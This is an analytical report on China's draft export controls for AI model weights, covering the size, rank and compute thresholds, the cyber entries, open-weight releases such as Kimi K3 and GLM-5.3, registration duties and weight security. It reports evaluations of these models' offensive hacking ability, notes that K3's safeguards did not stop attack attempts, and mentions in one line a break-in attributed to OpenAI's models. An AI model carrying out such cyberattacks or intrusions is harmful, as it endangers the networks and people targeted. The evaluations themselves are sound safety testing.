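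The size test is the easiest to apply, because anyone with the file can count the parameters. It also gives a sensible result for checkpoints. A checkpoint saved on the first day of training has as many parameters as the finished model, so it would be restricted from the start, even though it would be almost useless to a thief. But size is a poor guide to ability, and a developer could stay at 1.9 trillion parameters with little loss of performance.

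The rank test covers smaller models that are very capable, but it will cause more disputes. A model can rank third on one public evaluation and thirtieth on another. Its rank also depends on whether five versions of the same American model count as one entry or five. An unreleased model has no public rank, so its developer would have to run the evaluations and work out where it would rank.

Only a model's ranking at the time of export counts, so a model can also leave the restricted group without changing. A closed model ranked eighth in March may be fifteenth by September, and if it is below the other two thresholds, its developer could then sell the weights abroad without a licence.

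A model that meets none of these criteria might still be controlled as part of an AI agent. According to 荣, the draft restricts planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 dependent steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. It also covers technology that lets at least 60 agents work together or an agent reliably use at least 200 outside tools. An agent is usually a language model with ordinary software around it. If most of the planning ability is in the weights, a developer that licensed them abroad could arguably be exporting agent technology, even if the separate entry for large models didn't cover them.

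### Why size and rank matter before compute

The compute test sounds like the strictest of the three, but it is the least likely to matter for current Chinese models. A common estimate of training compute is:

**compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, for a total of about six.

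The formula uses active parameters because most large Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which divide their weights into groups and use only a few of the groups for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations. Both totals are roughly 3% of the threshold.

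Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and comfortably passes the size test, but it may not have reached the threshold of 10^26 training operations. If it uses between 3.2% and 5.5% of its parameters at a time, the shares in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, it has about 90 billion to 154 billion active parameters. Moonshot would then have had to train it on roughly 110 trillion to 190 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, seven to twelve times as many as it used for K2. Training on 40 trillion tokens would take only 22% to 37% of the threshold number of operations.

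The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers now use much more computing power for it than they did in 2024. Even if reinforcement learning doubled K3's total in the 40-trillion-token example, K3 would remain below the threshold.

The order would be different for a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after only 8.3 trillion tokens. Few developers build such models because they are so expensive to run.

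The chip shortage makes the compute test even harder to meet. A cluster of 10,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations per second, would need about 290 days to complete 10^26 operations. The test will therefore matter mainly for future models, as Chinese developers get more chips. For now, a developer that checked only its compute would often wrongly conclude that its model was unrestricted.

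### Models trained on core or important data

The draft prohibits the export of large models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service. If the models are trained on important data instead, it restricts their export. These entries set no minimum size, so a small specialised model could be under stricter control than Kimi K3.

The annex makes an exception to the rule, set at 0.1%, which is most naturally read as a share of the training data. The exception avoids controlling an entire model because of one graded document, but it could also allow a lot of text. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 15 billion tokens, or about 60 gigabytes. On that reading, a general model could qualify even if its training data included a far larger amount of important data than the metals company owns, but the company's adapter would not qualify, because it was trained almost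 entirely on smelter records.

Graded data's share of the dataset is easy to calculate but does not reliably show whether a foreign user could extract that data from the weights. A developer that relied on the exception would still have to comply with the data rules, whose requirements depend on the harm a leak could do.

The words "offer as a service" are also puzzling because, read strictly, they leave out a model that a company uses only inside its own factory, even though sending the model abroad might reveal just as much. The drafters may have meant to describe the kind of model rather than to create this gap.

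It is also unclear whether giving foreigners hosted access to these models counts as an export. When the spokesperson gave the assurance that hosted access is not an export, they referred to *restricted* models but not prohibited ones. A company that trained a model on core data and offered it to foreigners through an API could not safely rely on that assurance, and the core data rules would be a serious problem for it anyway.

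### Malicious code and vulnerability discovery

Two of the AI entries concern cyberattacks. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code (mutating it means rewriting it so that security software no longer recognises it). It would restrict exports of technology for using AI to help find vulnerabilities.

The distinction between the two is reasonable, because defenders routinely look for vulnerabilities to fix them, while a system that writes and disguises malware has few legitimate uses outside research.

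A strong general model can do some of what each entry describes, so the two entries, read literally, might cover it. The spokesperson expressed concern that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might obtain such technology, and a general model with its safeguards removed could be as useful to them as a specialised tool.

The draft as a whole makes this reading unlikely. Nearly every leading model can code well enough to produce some malware. If that ability triggered the prohibition, most leading models would be prohibited, and the separate entry that only restricts them would have almost no purpose. The automatic licence for open-sourcing would also have almost no purpose, since prohibited technology can't be licensed for export. The spokesperson also said that the great majority of AI technology would remain free to export.

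The entries therefore probably cover systems built or trained for the purpose, such as a model trained further on malware samples, or software that directs a general model through an attack. This would be close to the "specifically used" test in Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law. It is less clear whether the entries cover a general model with unusually strong hacking skills. If such a model could attack well-defended networks without expert help, officials would have a good reason to apply the prohibition, whatever the developer had built it for.

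Whether the draft covers general models was already a practical question when it appeared. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported the cyber entries alongside Zhipu's release of a new downloadable model that same month. A final version should settle the question, because a developer that releases a model in the wrong belief that it isn't prohibited can't undo the export by taking the weights down.

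If open-sourcing AI technology generally qualifies for an automatic licence, a company could publish a tool for finding vulnerabilities after little more than a filing, but the restricted entry would require an ordinary licence to sell the tool to one foreign bank. This would be an odd way to keep the tool from criminals, though it would make sense if officials expected publication to help defenders everywhere.

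### What the draft does with openness

The draft's treatment of a restricted model depends on what the developer does with it:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves the model to foreigners through an API, app, website or online software | Not an export of the model |
| Provides a lightweight version that runs on users' own devices | Not an export of the model |
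| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | Export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Sells the weights to a foreign buyer | Export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Passes on weights that are already public | Outside the rules |

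Even with an automatic licence, a developer would have to tell the ministry about a model before publishing it. The spokesperson said that developers could "basically" export as soon as they filed, which leaves some room for a refusal or a delay. An official who disliked what the filing described could also telephone the company, and Chinese companies tend to take such calls seriously.

The exemption for public technology covers only the weights that have been published. If a developer publishes a finished model but keeps the earlier checkpoints, the checkpoints are not in the public domain, and neither is a private version that it trains further for a particular customer. A foreign customer can avoid this problem by downloading the public weights and doing the extra training itself.

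Publication would also make later transfers unrestricted. A Chinese company that wants to give a restricted model's weights privately to an American competitor needs an ordinary licence, which the ministry may refuse. If the company instead publishes the weights under an automatic licence, the competitor can download them the same day, though it would not have exclusive access. The ordinary licence is therefore a barrier only for developers that want to keep their weights closed.

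The draft would also make automatic licences available to Chinese companies when they build and run their own data centres abroad, have chips manufactured there, do joint research with foreign resources or help to write international standards. The spokesperson promised further support for exports that members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization need for training and sharing technology. Pakistan might therefore get easier access to a restricted model than France, although the ministry said the revision was not aimed at any country.

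When a Chinese company trains a model from scratch in Malaysia, the weights are created outside China and so never leave it, though the company may have exported the training code or its engineers' know-how. Such cases may not stay rare, because Chinese companies are so short of chips.

### Four models

荣 tried the draft on four leading models:

| Model | Parameters | Test it meets | Weights | Result under the draft |
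|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Size | Closed | Restricted |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Size and rank | Public | Published weights are outside the rules |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion | Size | Public in an open version | Published weights are outside the rules |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Rank | Public | Published weights are outside the rules |

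The draft would seriously affect only one of the four models, ERNIE 5.0. Baidu could keep selling API access, and could probably run the model on its own cloud in Singapore under an automatic licence, but it would need an ordinary licence to install the model in a Malaysian bank's data centre. If Baidu found this too slow, it could publish the weights and let the bank download them, because the draft would control unpublished weights more strictly than published ones.

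Kimi K3 passes the size test by a wide margin and almost certainly passes the rank test. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that it topped a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding within a day of its launch. *China: AI's open weights and closed doors* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE, reports that independent evaluators put it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks. Neither result matters for the files already published. If Moonshot released a stronger version, however, it would currently need to register the release, and would need an automatic licence once the draft took effect.

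The open version of Qwen3.8-Max is in the same position. An improved version that Alibaba kept for its own cloud would remain restricted.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows why the drafters included a rank test. It has fewer than 2 trillion parameters, but 荣 counts it among the world's ten best models. The exemption applies because DeepSeek had already published the complete weights under the MIT licence. If DeepSeek had kept the model closed, whether it was restricted would have depended entirely on a ranking that changes every few weeks.

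### The registration duty already in force

China's Ministry of Commerce says the duty to register listed technology before export, in force since 16 October, also covers exports that were already under way but not complete. The duty will last until the revised Catalogue takes effect.

To register, the exporter reports who it is, who will receive the technology, the destination, what the technology is for and the expected price. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not mention any approval, waiting period or specific penalty. Companies have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

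Open releases are covered too, because one of the triggers is a licence to use Chinese technology abroad, and an open licence gives people in every country permission to use the weights. The form fits open releases badly because the developer can't name the recipients, and in most cases the announcement calls for a separate form for each one. Presumably the ministry accepts "the public" as the recipient.

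Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型* (2026) reported on 23 October that MiniMax, a Shanghai developer listed in Hong Kong, had completed registration both for open-sourcing models and for licensing them abroad. The registration took at most a week. It covered recently released models as well as ones that MiniMax still expected to release, which suggests that developers can register a release in advance.

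The announcement requires registration for every technology in its annex, including those it proposes to prohibit. The prohibition has no force until the final list takes effect, so in theory an exporter of AI-driven malware technology only needs to register. But registering would disclose the planned export to the government. The Foreign Trade Law lets the ministry, with approval, temporarily restrict or ban a technology outside the Catalogue, and the Cybersecurity Law might also apply.

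For now, the main effect of registration is that ministry officials will learn which companies license their weights abroad, to whom and for how much, before they settle the final thresholds.

### Do the ministry's reasons fit the rules?

The ministry's spokesperson gave two main reasons for the AI entries, which were to keep AI safe and under human control and to encourage open-source development and international cooperation. On safety, according to 谢 and 黄, the spokesperson warned that malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and that in the wrong hands it might endanger "the common security of humanity". The general explanation for the revision also mentioned the risk of losing control of technology and of its "improper" spread.

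The stated reasons are only limited evidence of what officials want, because the law prescribes much of the wording. The 2023 Catalogue's grounds for prohibiting an export are national security, public interests or morals, the protection of health and the environment, other Chinese laws, and treaties. Commercial advantage is not a listed ground, so a ministry that wanted to protect a profitable lead would have to describe it as a matter of national security. The draft does this for solar panels too, and the spokesperson cited their growing use in aerospace and defence.

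The entry on malicious code does fit a fear of dangerous technology, because it completely bans the export of something that would be harmful in almost anyone's hands. But it would not stop a company from passing the same technology to someone inside China.

The entry on large models fits that fear much less well. None of its three tests measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or attack a hospital. Size and compute are rough substitutes at best. The rank test has a possible safety rationale, similar to the one in DeepSeek's risk policy, because a model weaker than what attackers already have adds little danger. But that holds only if models are compared with other *downloadable* models, and the draft also ranks them against closed American ones, which a terrorist can't run unsupervised. A Chinese model in eleventh place might be the best one available to download, and the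 rank test would not cover it.

The spokesperson said the ministries plan to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a lead, which has no value once others have caught up. It makes less sense if the aim is to prevent harm, since a method for making malware can still do damage after a better one exists. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) likewise paraphrased officials and experts as describing an effort to "protect core technologies" while staying open.

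But the automatic licence also conflicts with the aim of protecting the weights. If the Chinese government thought the weights of the country's ten best models were too valuable for foreigners to have, it would not promise almost immediate permission to publish them. The two policies are consistent if officials mainly object to selective transfers, in which one foreign company gets a Chinese model on private terms or buys the business that made it. Publication gives no one that advantage, and it increases China's influence.

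The best explanation of the draft as written seems to be that danger accounts for a few specific entries, protection of a technological lead for the thresholds, and the wish to spread Chinese models for the exemptions. How officials handle the first automatic licence for a really dangerous model would test this explanation better than anything the spokesperson said.

### The American rule with the same number

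The United States proposed to control weights 21 months earlier, in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule mainly limited exports of advanced chips. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) reported that it also required licences for exporting the weights of models above a compute threshold, with exceptions for allies. The threshold was 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was scrapping the rule.

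Chinese officials had the chance to study the American AI diffusion rule. A commerce ministry website carries *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese summary of the rule that the think tank CCID hoped would help "relevant departments". It is dated 19 May 2025, just after the Americans abandoned the rule. This doesn't prove that the ministry copied the 10^26 figure from the rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used it as the threshold above which developers had to report to the government, and it has since become a conventional definition of a very large training run.

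The American rule used compute alone as its test and exempted all published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling those would achieve little. China's draft adds the size and rank tests, which cover models well below 10^26, and calls for a filing even for a new open release. On paper, it is therefore slightly stricter about open weights than the American rule was, though China publishes far more of them.

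The American rule also sorted countries into groups. Close allies could receive weights under exceptions, while a licence to export them to China was almost impossible to get. The Chinese draft has no such groups, apart from the promised help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

The American rule addressed theft as well as trade. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) noted that the rule was meant to tighten security around the weights of the most advanced models. Companies had to meet security conditions to use the rule's easier routes for data centres abroad.

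The Chinese ministry has announced nothing comparable about its own draft. The announcement does not require developers to secure their weights, for example by encrypting them or limiting who can copy them, or to report a theft. It regulates deliberate acts by exporters, such as selling, licensing or publishing weights, so it does not cover a company whose weights are stolen by a foreign hacker. The company's duty to protect its weights comes from the Cybersecurity Law.

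A listing could still raise the custody standard indirectly, because it would strengthen the case for grading unreleased weights as important data. If an authority confirmed that grade, the developer would have to keep the weights on a system at level 3 or above. The data regulators and the police would enforce this duty, even though the commerce ministry's listing had led to it.

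## What developers and regulators have done with frontier weights

Officials can apply any of these laws strictly or hardly at all, so the three views also need checking against what officials and developers have actually done. Each view predicts something different:

| View | Strong new models | Unreleased weights | Leaks and theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights are assets | Developers keep them, and foreigners get hosted access at most | Close official supervision of storage and staff, whatever the model can do | Harsh punishment, above all when a foreign company benefits |
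| Weights are a proliferation hazard | Officials delay or block dangerous models, at home as well as abroad | Strictest protection for the most dangerous models | Punishment according to what the model can do, for careless developers as well as thieves |
| Weights should be published | Quick release, with official praise | Ordinary commercial secrecy until release, and protection from tampering | Little alarm about an early leak, but punishment for sabotage and backdoors |

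A company's decision to publish weights tells us more than good security for unreleased ones, because any company guards a product it has not launched. But publication is revealing only if officials knew about the release in time and could have stopped it. Both conditions held in the summer of 2026. The commerce ministry was already discussing limits with leading developers, and CNAS notes that the options extended to barring public release. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop a company from publishing weights, through the law or by other means.

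### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule according to Cheung and Wang.

Officials in Beijing could read a foreign assessment of K3's hacking ability four days before the upload. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies published the joint evaluation on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), using two kinds of task. The first, ExploitBench, is a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, which the best American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

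The second task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the task was easier than breaking into a real bank. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

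Moonshot published the weights anyway, and Beijing did not stop it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, had written on 17 July that he was surprised the Chinese government still allowed such a capable model to be open. Two days after the upload, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) praised the new generation of open models for bringing affordable computing tools to poorer countries.

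This is very hard to reconcile with the asset view. The hazard view fits a little better, since K3 was clearly weaker than American models already in use, and officials may have thought the extra danger tolerable. Webster offers another reason for their patience. The leading Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, so officials can expect American companies to encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block later Chinese releases. Blocking those releases would not recall K3's weights, which are already public.

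### GLM-5.3

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, according to CAISI (2026). When it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Zhipu wanted time to test it and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Zhipu published the weights on schedule.

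*GLM-5.3*, the model card that accompanies the weights, gives the model's size as 753 billion parameters and reports that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Zhipu had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, so the company must have expected some improvement. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. Zhipu's figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match those of the government testers, which makes its figure for the new model easier to believe. On a separate 869-task test, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for the best American model in the comparison.

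Outside testers disagree about how close GLM-5.3 is to the frontier. EconoTimes reports that CAISI combined several benchmarks and put it about four months behind the leading American models. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete, working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410. Anthropic had considered Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave it only to organisations it trusted, whereas Zhipu made GLM-5.3 available to everyone, though it was almost as capable on that one test.

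All of the improvement came from further training of the same base model, so GLM-5.3 is no larger than GLM-5.2. Its hacking ability rose sharply, but the model is no closer to the October draft's size threshold.

The two-week delay gives defenders only a short time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. Zhipu claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Zhipu also announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing, which suggests that it saw the tests as a way to prepare for release rather than to decide whether to release at all. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations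 to register before using their most capable hacking models. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The company also had a defensive argument, that a defender with its own copy of the weights does not need anyone's permission to use them. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after the guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests for help.

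Axios presents the delay as Zhipu's own decision and mentions no Chinese regulator, though officials could have spoken to the company privately. Zhipu had attended the commerce ministry's meetings a few weeks earlier, so it knew what worried officials, and a short voluntary delay is an easy way to persuade them that they don't need a compulsory one. In July, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China had guessed that the state would create a gap like this between hosted access and downloadable weights. The gap appeared within a month, but according to published accounts, Zhipu created it rather than the state.

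Other developers have also become more cautious about hacking. Concordia AI reported in October that Kimi was curbing offensive cyber uses and that ByteDance had a new safety department. The hazard view therefore describes some developers' behaviour fairly well, but the government's less well, since officials let the summer's most capable open hacking model be released on the date its developer had chosen.

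### Models that stay closed

ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, though The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that it open-sources others. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max and later those of the strongest version of Qwen 3.6, which it offered only through its API. At first glance, this is what developers would do if Beijing wanted weights to stay under Chinese control.

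Webster thinks business is the more likely explanation in Alibaba's case. Alibaba is a very large cloud provider, so unlike a start-up short of chips, it has the machines to serve users itself and plenty of other services to sell them. But start-ups also face commercial pressure to close their models. Technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist's writer that their research team favoured openness because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models.

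Alibaba then went back to publishing its best weights. By mid-August it had released weights for the "Max" model in the Qwen 3.8 series and, like Moonshot, was asking outside companies that host the model for a share of their revenue. The ministry had been talking to Alibaba about limiting foreign access only weeks earlier, so the timing of the release makes it less likely that officials had pressed the company to keep its best weights in China.

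A closed model is good evidence for the asset view only if the developer wanted to release the weights and an official refused to allow it. ByteDance and Alibaba each had their own reasons to withhold weights, so their closed models aren't good evidence for that view.

### Releases since the registration rule

Since 16 October, developers have had to register exports of technology on the draft list, including open releases. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a CCTV-affiliated account, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered.

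Some English reports made this sound like permission. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described it as state approval, and Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quoted the account as saying that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese text, reproduced in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), says only that the two companies had gone through the registration formalities and completed their open-sourcing and overseas licensing. This fits the ministries' announcement, since registration is not a licence. People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so this wasn't the company's entry into foreign markets.

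The industry's first reaction was relief. A securities analyst who covers these companies said many foreign customers had been holding back because they were unsure of the legal risk of using Chinese models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). The founder of a start-up that sells to businesses abroad said smaller companies had been conservative because they had to guess where the legal limits were. Both expected the registrations to help. They have an interest in saying so, but companies can plan more easily when they know the procedure.

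Two quick registrations are weak evidence of how officials will behave when a model worries them. Both companies are prominent, and people running a state-affiliated account who want to reassure foreign users will naturally publicise successes. A stalled registration would be less likely to reach the press. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, so the report about DeepSeek relies mainly on the account's claim.

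Moonshot is a better test case because its models are so large. On 27 November, People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported that the company had recently released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world. The largest open model must be at least as large as K3, so K3.1 Pro easily exceeds the draft's size threshold. If the release came after 16 October, as "recently" suggests, Moonshot had to register it first.

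| Model | Parameters | What the developer did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 753 billion | Released as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Published on 27 July, 11 days after launch |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion | Published by mid-August |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 753 billion | Published in late August, two weeks after launch |
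| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | At least as many as K3 | Published by late November |

Six weeks after the ministries proposed restricting models of this size, People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, celebrated the release of the largest one yet. The government would hardly have allowed this if it regretted the release, so the coverage is some of the clearest evidence that officials want strong weights published.

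### What developers disclose about security

Developers disclose much less about how they guard weights before release. Zhipu made the most explicit promise when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The commitments are voluntary and did not set up any inspection.

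In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published a domestic set of safety commitments, which 17 companies signed at first, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect data, secure their infrastructure and be more open about their work. The infrastructure commitment would reasonably cover the servers that hold checkpoints, but it is too general for an outsider to learn from it how many engineers can copy a weight file or whether anyone would notice the copying.

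The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025, sorts models into three zones. Developers can deploy a green-zone model with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone they should add safeguards and control who uses the model, and in the red zone they should suspend deployment or even development. The yellow zone matters most for weights, because a developer can't control who uses a model that anyone may download. Read strictly, the framework would have developers offer a yellow-zone model only as a hosted service until they had reduced the danger.

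Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models that month and placed none in the red zone, but it placed most in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. Chinese developers still continued to publish weights. This broke no rule because the framework is voluntary, but its categories have evidently not determined which weights developers release.

Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 is the best recent example of a Chinese company deliberately limiting access to unreleased weights, but few details are public. The model card covers benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but not how Zhipu protected the files during the two weeks. Axios' account mentions "controlled environments" without describing them. If partners used the model on Zhipu's own machines, the company had to guard only its own copies, but if Zhipu installed the model on their machines, it also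 relied on every partner's security.

Developers can disclose more about their security without helping thieves. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced that it required two people to authorise certain access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. These are the two controls against insiders that the Chinese level 3 baseline lacks. A Chinese developer could have both without disclosing them, or could have neither.

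Companies that go public have to disclose somewhat more. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Hong Kong's rules require a prospectus to describe the main risks to the business. But a warning to investors that hackers might steal a company's technology does not show how well the company protects it.

The government may know far more than the public does from MLPS filings and tests. The close supervision of unreleased weights that the asset view predicts could therefore be happening largely out of sight, so outsiders can't use it as evidence for or against any of the three views.

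### Leaks and penalties

DeepSeek's exposed database is the best-known security failure at a Chinese AI developer. In January 2025, days after its reasoning model made DeepSeek famous, researchers at the security company Wiz searched the open internet for DeepSeek's systems and within minutes found a database that anyone could enter without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' conversations with the chatbot, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor could also have changed or deleted the contents. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database.

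Wiz did not list model weights among what it found. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its two leading models, so a thief would have gained little from copying those. Unreleased weights were at risk indirectly, because secret keys can open other systems. Wiz also warned that, depending on how DeepSeek had set up the database, an intruder might have used it to read other files on the same server. Those could have included a checkpoint if an engineer had left one there. Wiz did not try this, so nobody outside DeepSeek knows how far an intruder could have got.

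The incident looks like a clear failure to meet the custody duty in the Cybersecurity Law. Fines under that law and the Data Security Law were modest, but because users' conversations were exposed, the Personal Information Protection Law also applied, and serious violations of it can cost up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. Regulators could therefore impose a much larger fine for exposing users' chats than for exposing the company's technology.

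Wiz's account ends with DeepSeek closing the database and doesn't cover what Chinese regulators did. Soon afterwards, on 30 January, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's service, and in February South Korea's had new downloads of the app suspended. Both actions concerned DeepSeek's general handling of personal data, not model weights.

Chinese regulators could have acted even if no penalties have been reported. Article 44 of the Data Security Law lets them summon a company for a talk and require it to fix a risk without penalizing it. If they do impose a penalty, the Administrative Penalty Law requires them to publish the decision only if it has "a certain social impact". A warning to a developer over a badly protected server could easily fall below that threshold.

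Regulators can also publish part of a case and withhold the rest. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan under the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, and described the company's misuse of personal data at some length. It also said that a security review had found data handling that seriously affected national security, and that it would not disclose the details for that reason. If a developer lost the weights of a model that officials considered dangerous, they would be more likely to withhold the details about the weights than any other part of the case.

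Companies have their own reasons to keep quiet, since a developer that tells the press its weights were stolen reveals its weak security to customers and other thieves. ByteDance's dispute with its former intern became public partly because people were already spreading exaggerated accounts of the damage online. The company, which had dismissed him in August 2024, denied that he had affected its commercial models.
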